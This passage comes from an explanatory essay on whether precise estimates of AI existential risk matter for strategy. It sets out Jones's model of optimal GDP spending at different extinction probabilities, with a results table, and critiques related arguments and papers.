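People who give different probabilities may still agree on what to do. *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that a 1% chance of existential catastrophe this century would already make AI the largest such risk, ahead of nuclear war and pandemics, and that raising the figure to 99% would hardly change which safety projects are worth trying. The safety measure in this section's example fits that argument, since it is worthwhile at both probabilities.

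In a comment, the author adds that the starting risk doesn't matter because lowering it from 10% to 1%, or from 99% to 90%, makes the future ten times as valuable in expectation. This is wrong for the first change, which raises the chance of survival only from 90% to 99%. But both changes add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, so they are equally valuable if a surviving future is worth the same in each case.

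A commenter who works on setting priorities disagreed strongly. He wrote that he would "happily accept" robust and widely credible estimates instead of billions of dollars for reducing the risk. Such estimates determine budgets, how long a company should delay a release for safety tests, and sometimes whether an action helps at all. For example, a government that fears losing an AI race to a rival has to weigh the danger of losing against the danger that racing will cause an accident. Another commenter noted that people don't even agree on the order of magnitude, so much depends on the assumption that everyone's estimate is above 1%.

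Jones shows how strongly a budget can depend on the probability. He models a typical American who can spend part of her income for ten years to reduce a one-off risk of extinction at the end of that period. In his central case the risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter. He values a life at $10 million, as American regulators commonly do, and gives no weight to future generations.

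At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the economy produces per person each year. After allowing for the limits on what spending can achieve, Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year. The table gives his results for other risks, along with three that follow from putting the ends of the official's two ranges into his equation. (The 2022 medians covered the years to 2100 rather than one decade, so these three rows are only illustrations.)

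| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.38% | About 5% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 3% | About 27% |
| 20% | About 46% |

Under his equation, the right amount to spend is zero when the risk is below about 0.24%. A risk range of 0.38–3%, which was enough to decide on the safety measure, gives a budget of anywhere from 5% to 27% of GDP. The wide range of 0.01–20% gives anywhere from nothing to almost half of GDP.

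The best budget also depends on how much of the risk spending could remove, which is uncertain too. If spending could remove at most a fifth of a 1% risk, instead of half, the best budget would fall from 15.8% to 5.9% of GDP. Jones therefore ran ten million simulations in which every risk between 0% and 2% was equally likely and the other main inputs varied too. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations. When he let the risk go up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%. The results therefore depended heavily on the range he chose for the risk. Either average isn't necessarily the best budget for a real government, because the best budget in each simulation assumes the inputs are known, and a government has to choose one budget without knowing them.

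Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact right amount to spend, but that it was far above present spending. He also said that even a 1% risk would justify economically large action. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appeal to the distant future. Both conclusions can hold despite considerable disagreement about the risk, as long as it isn't very small and money can reduce it.

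Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similar result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on Yann LeCun's low estimate, which they represent by a probability of 0.01, or 1%. But Wikipedia's table lists LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%, less than a hundredth of that figure. Under Jones's equation, optimal spending at a risk of 0.01% is zero.
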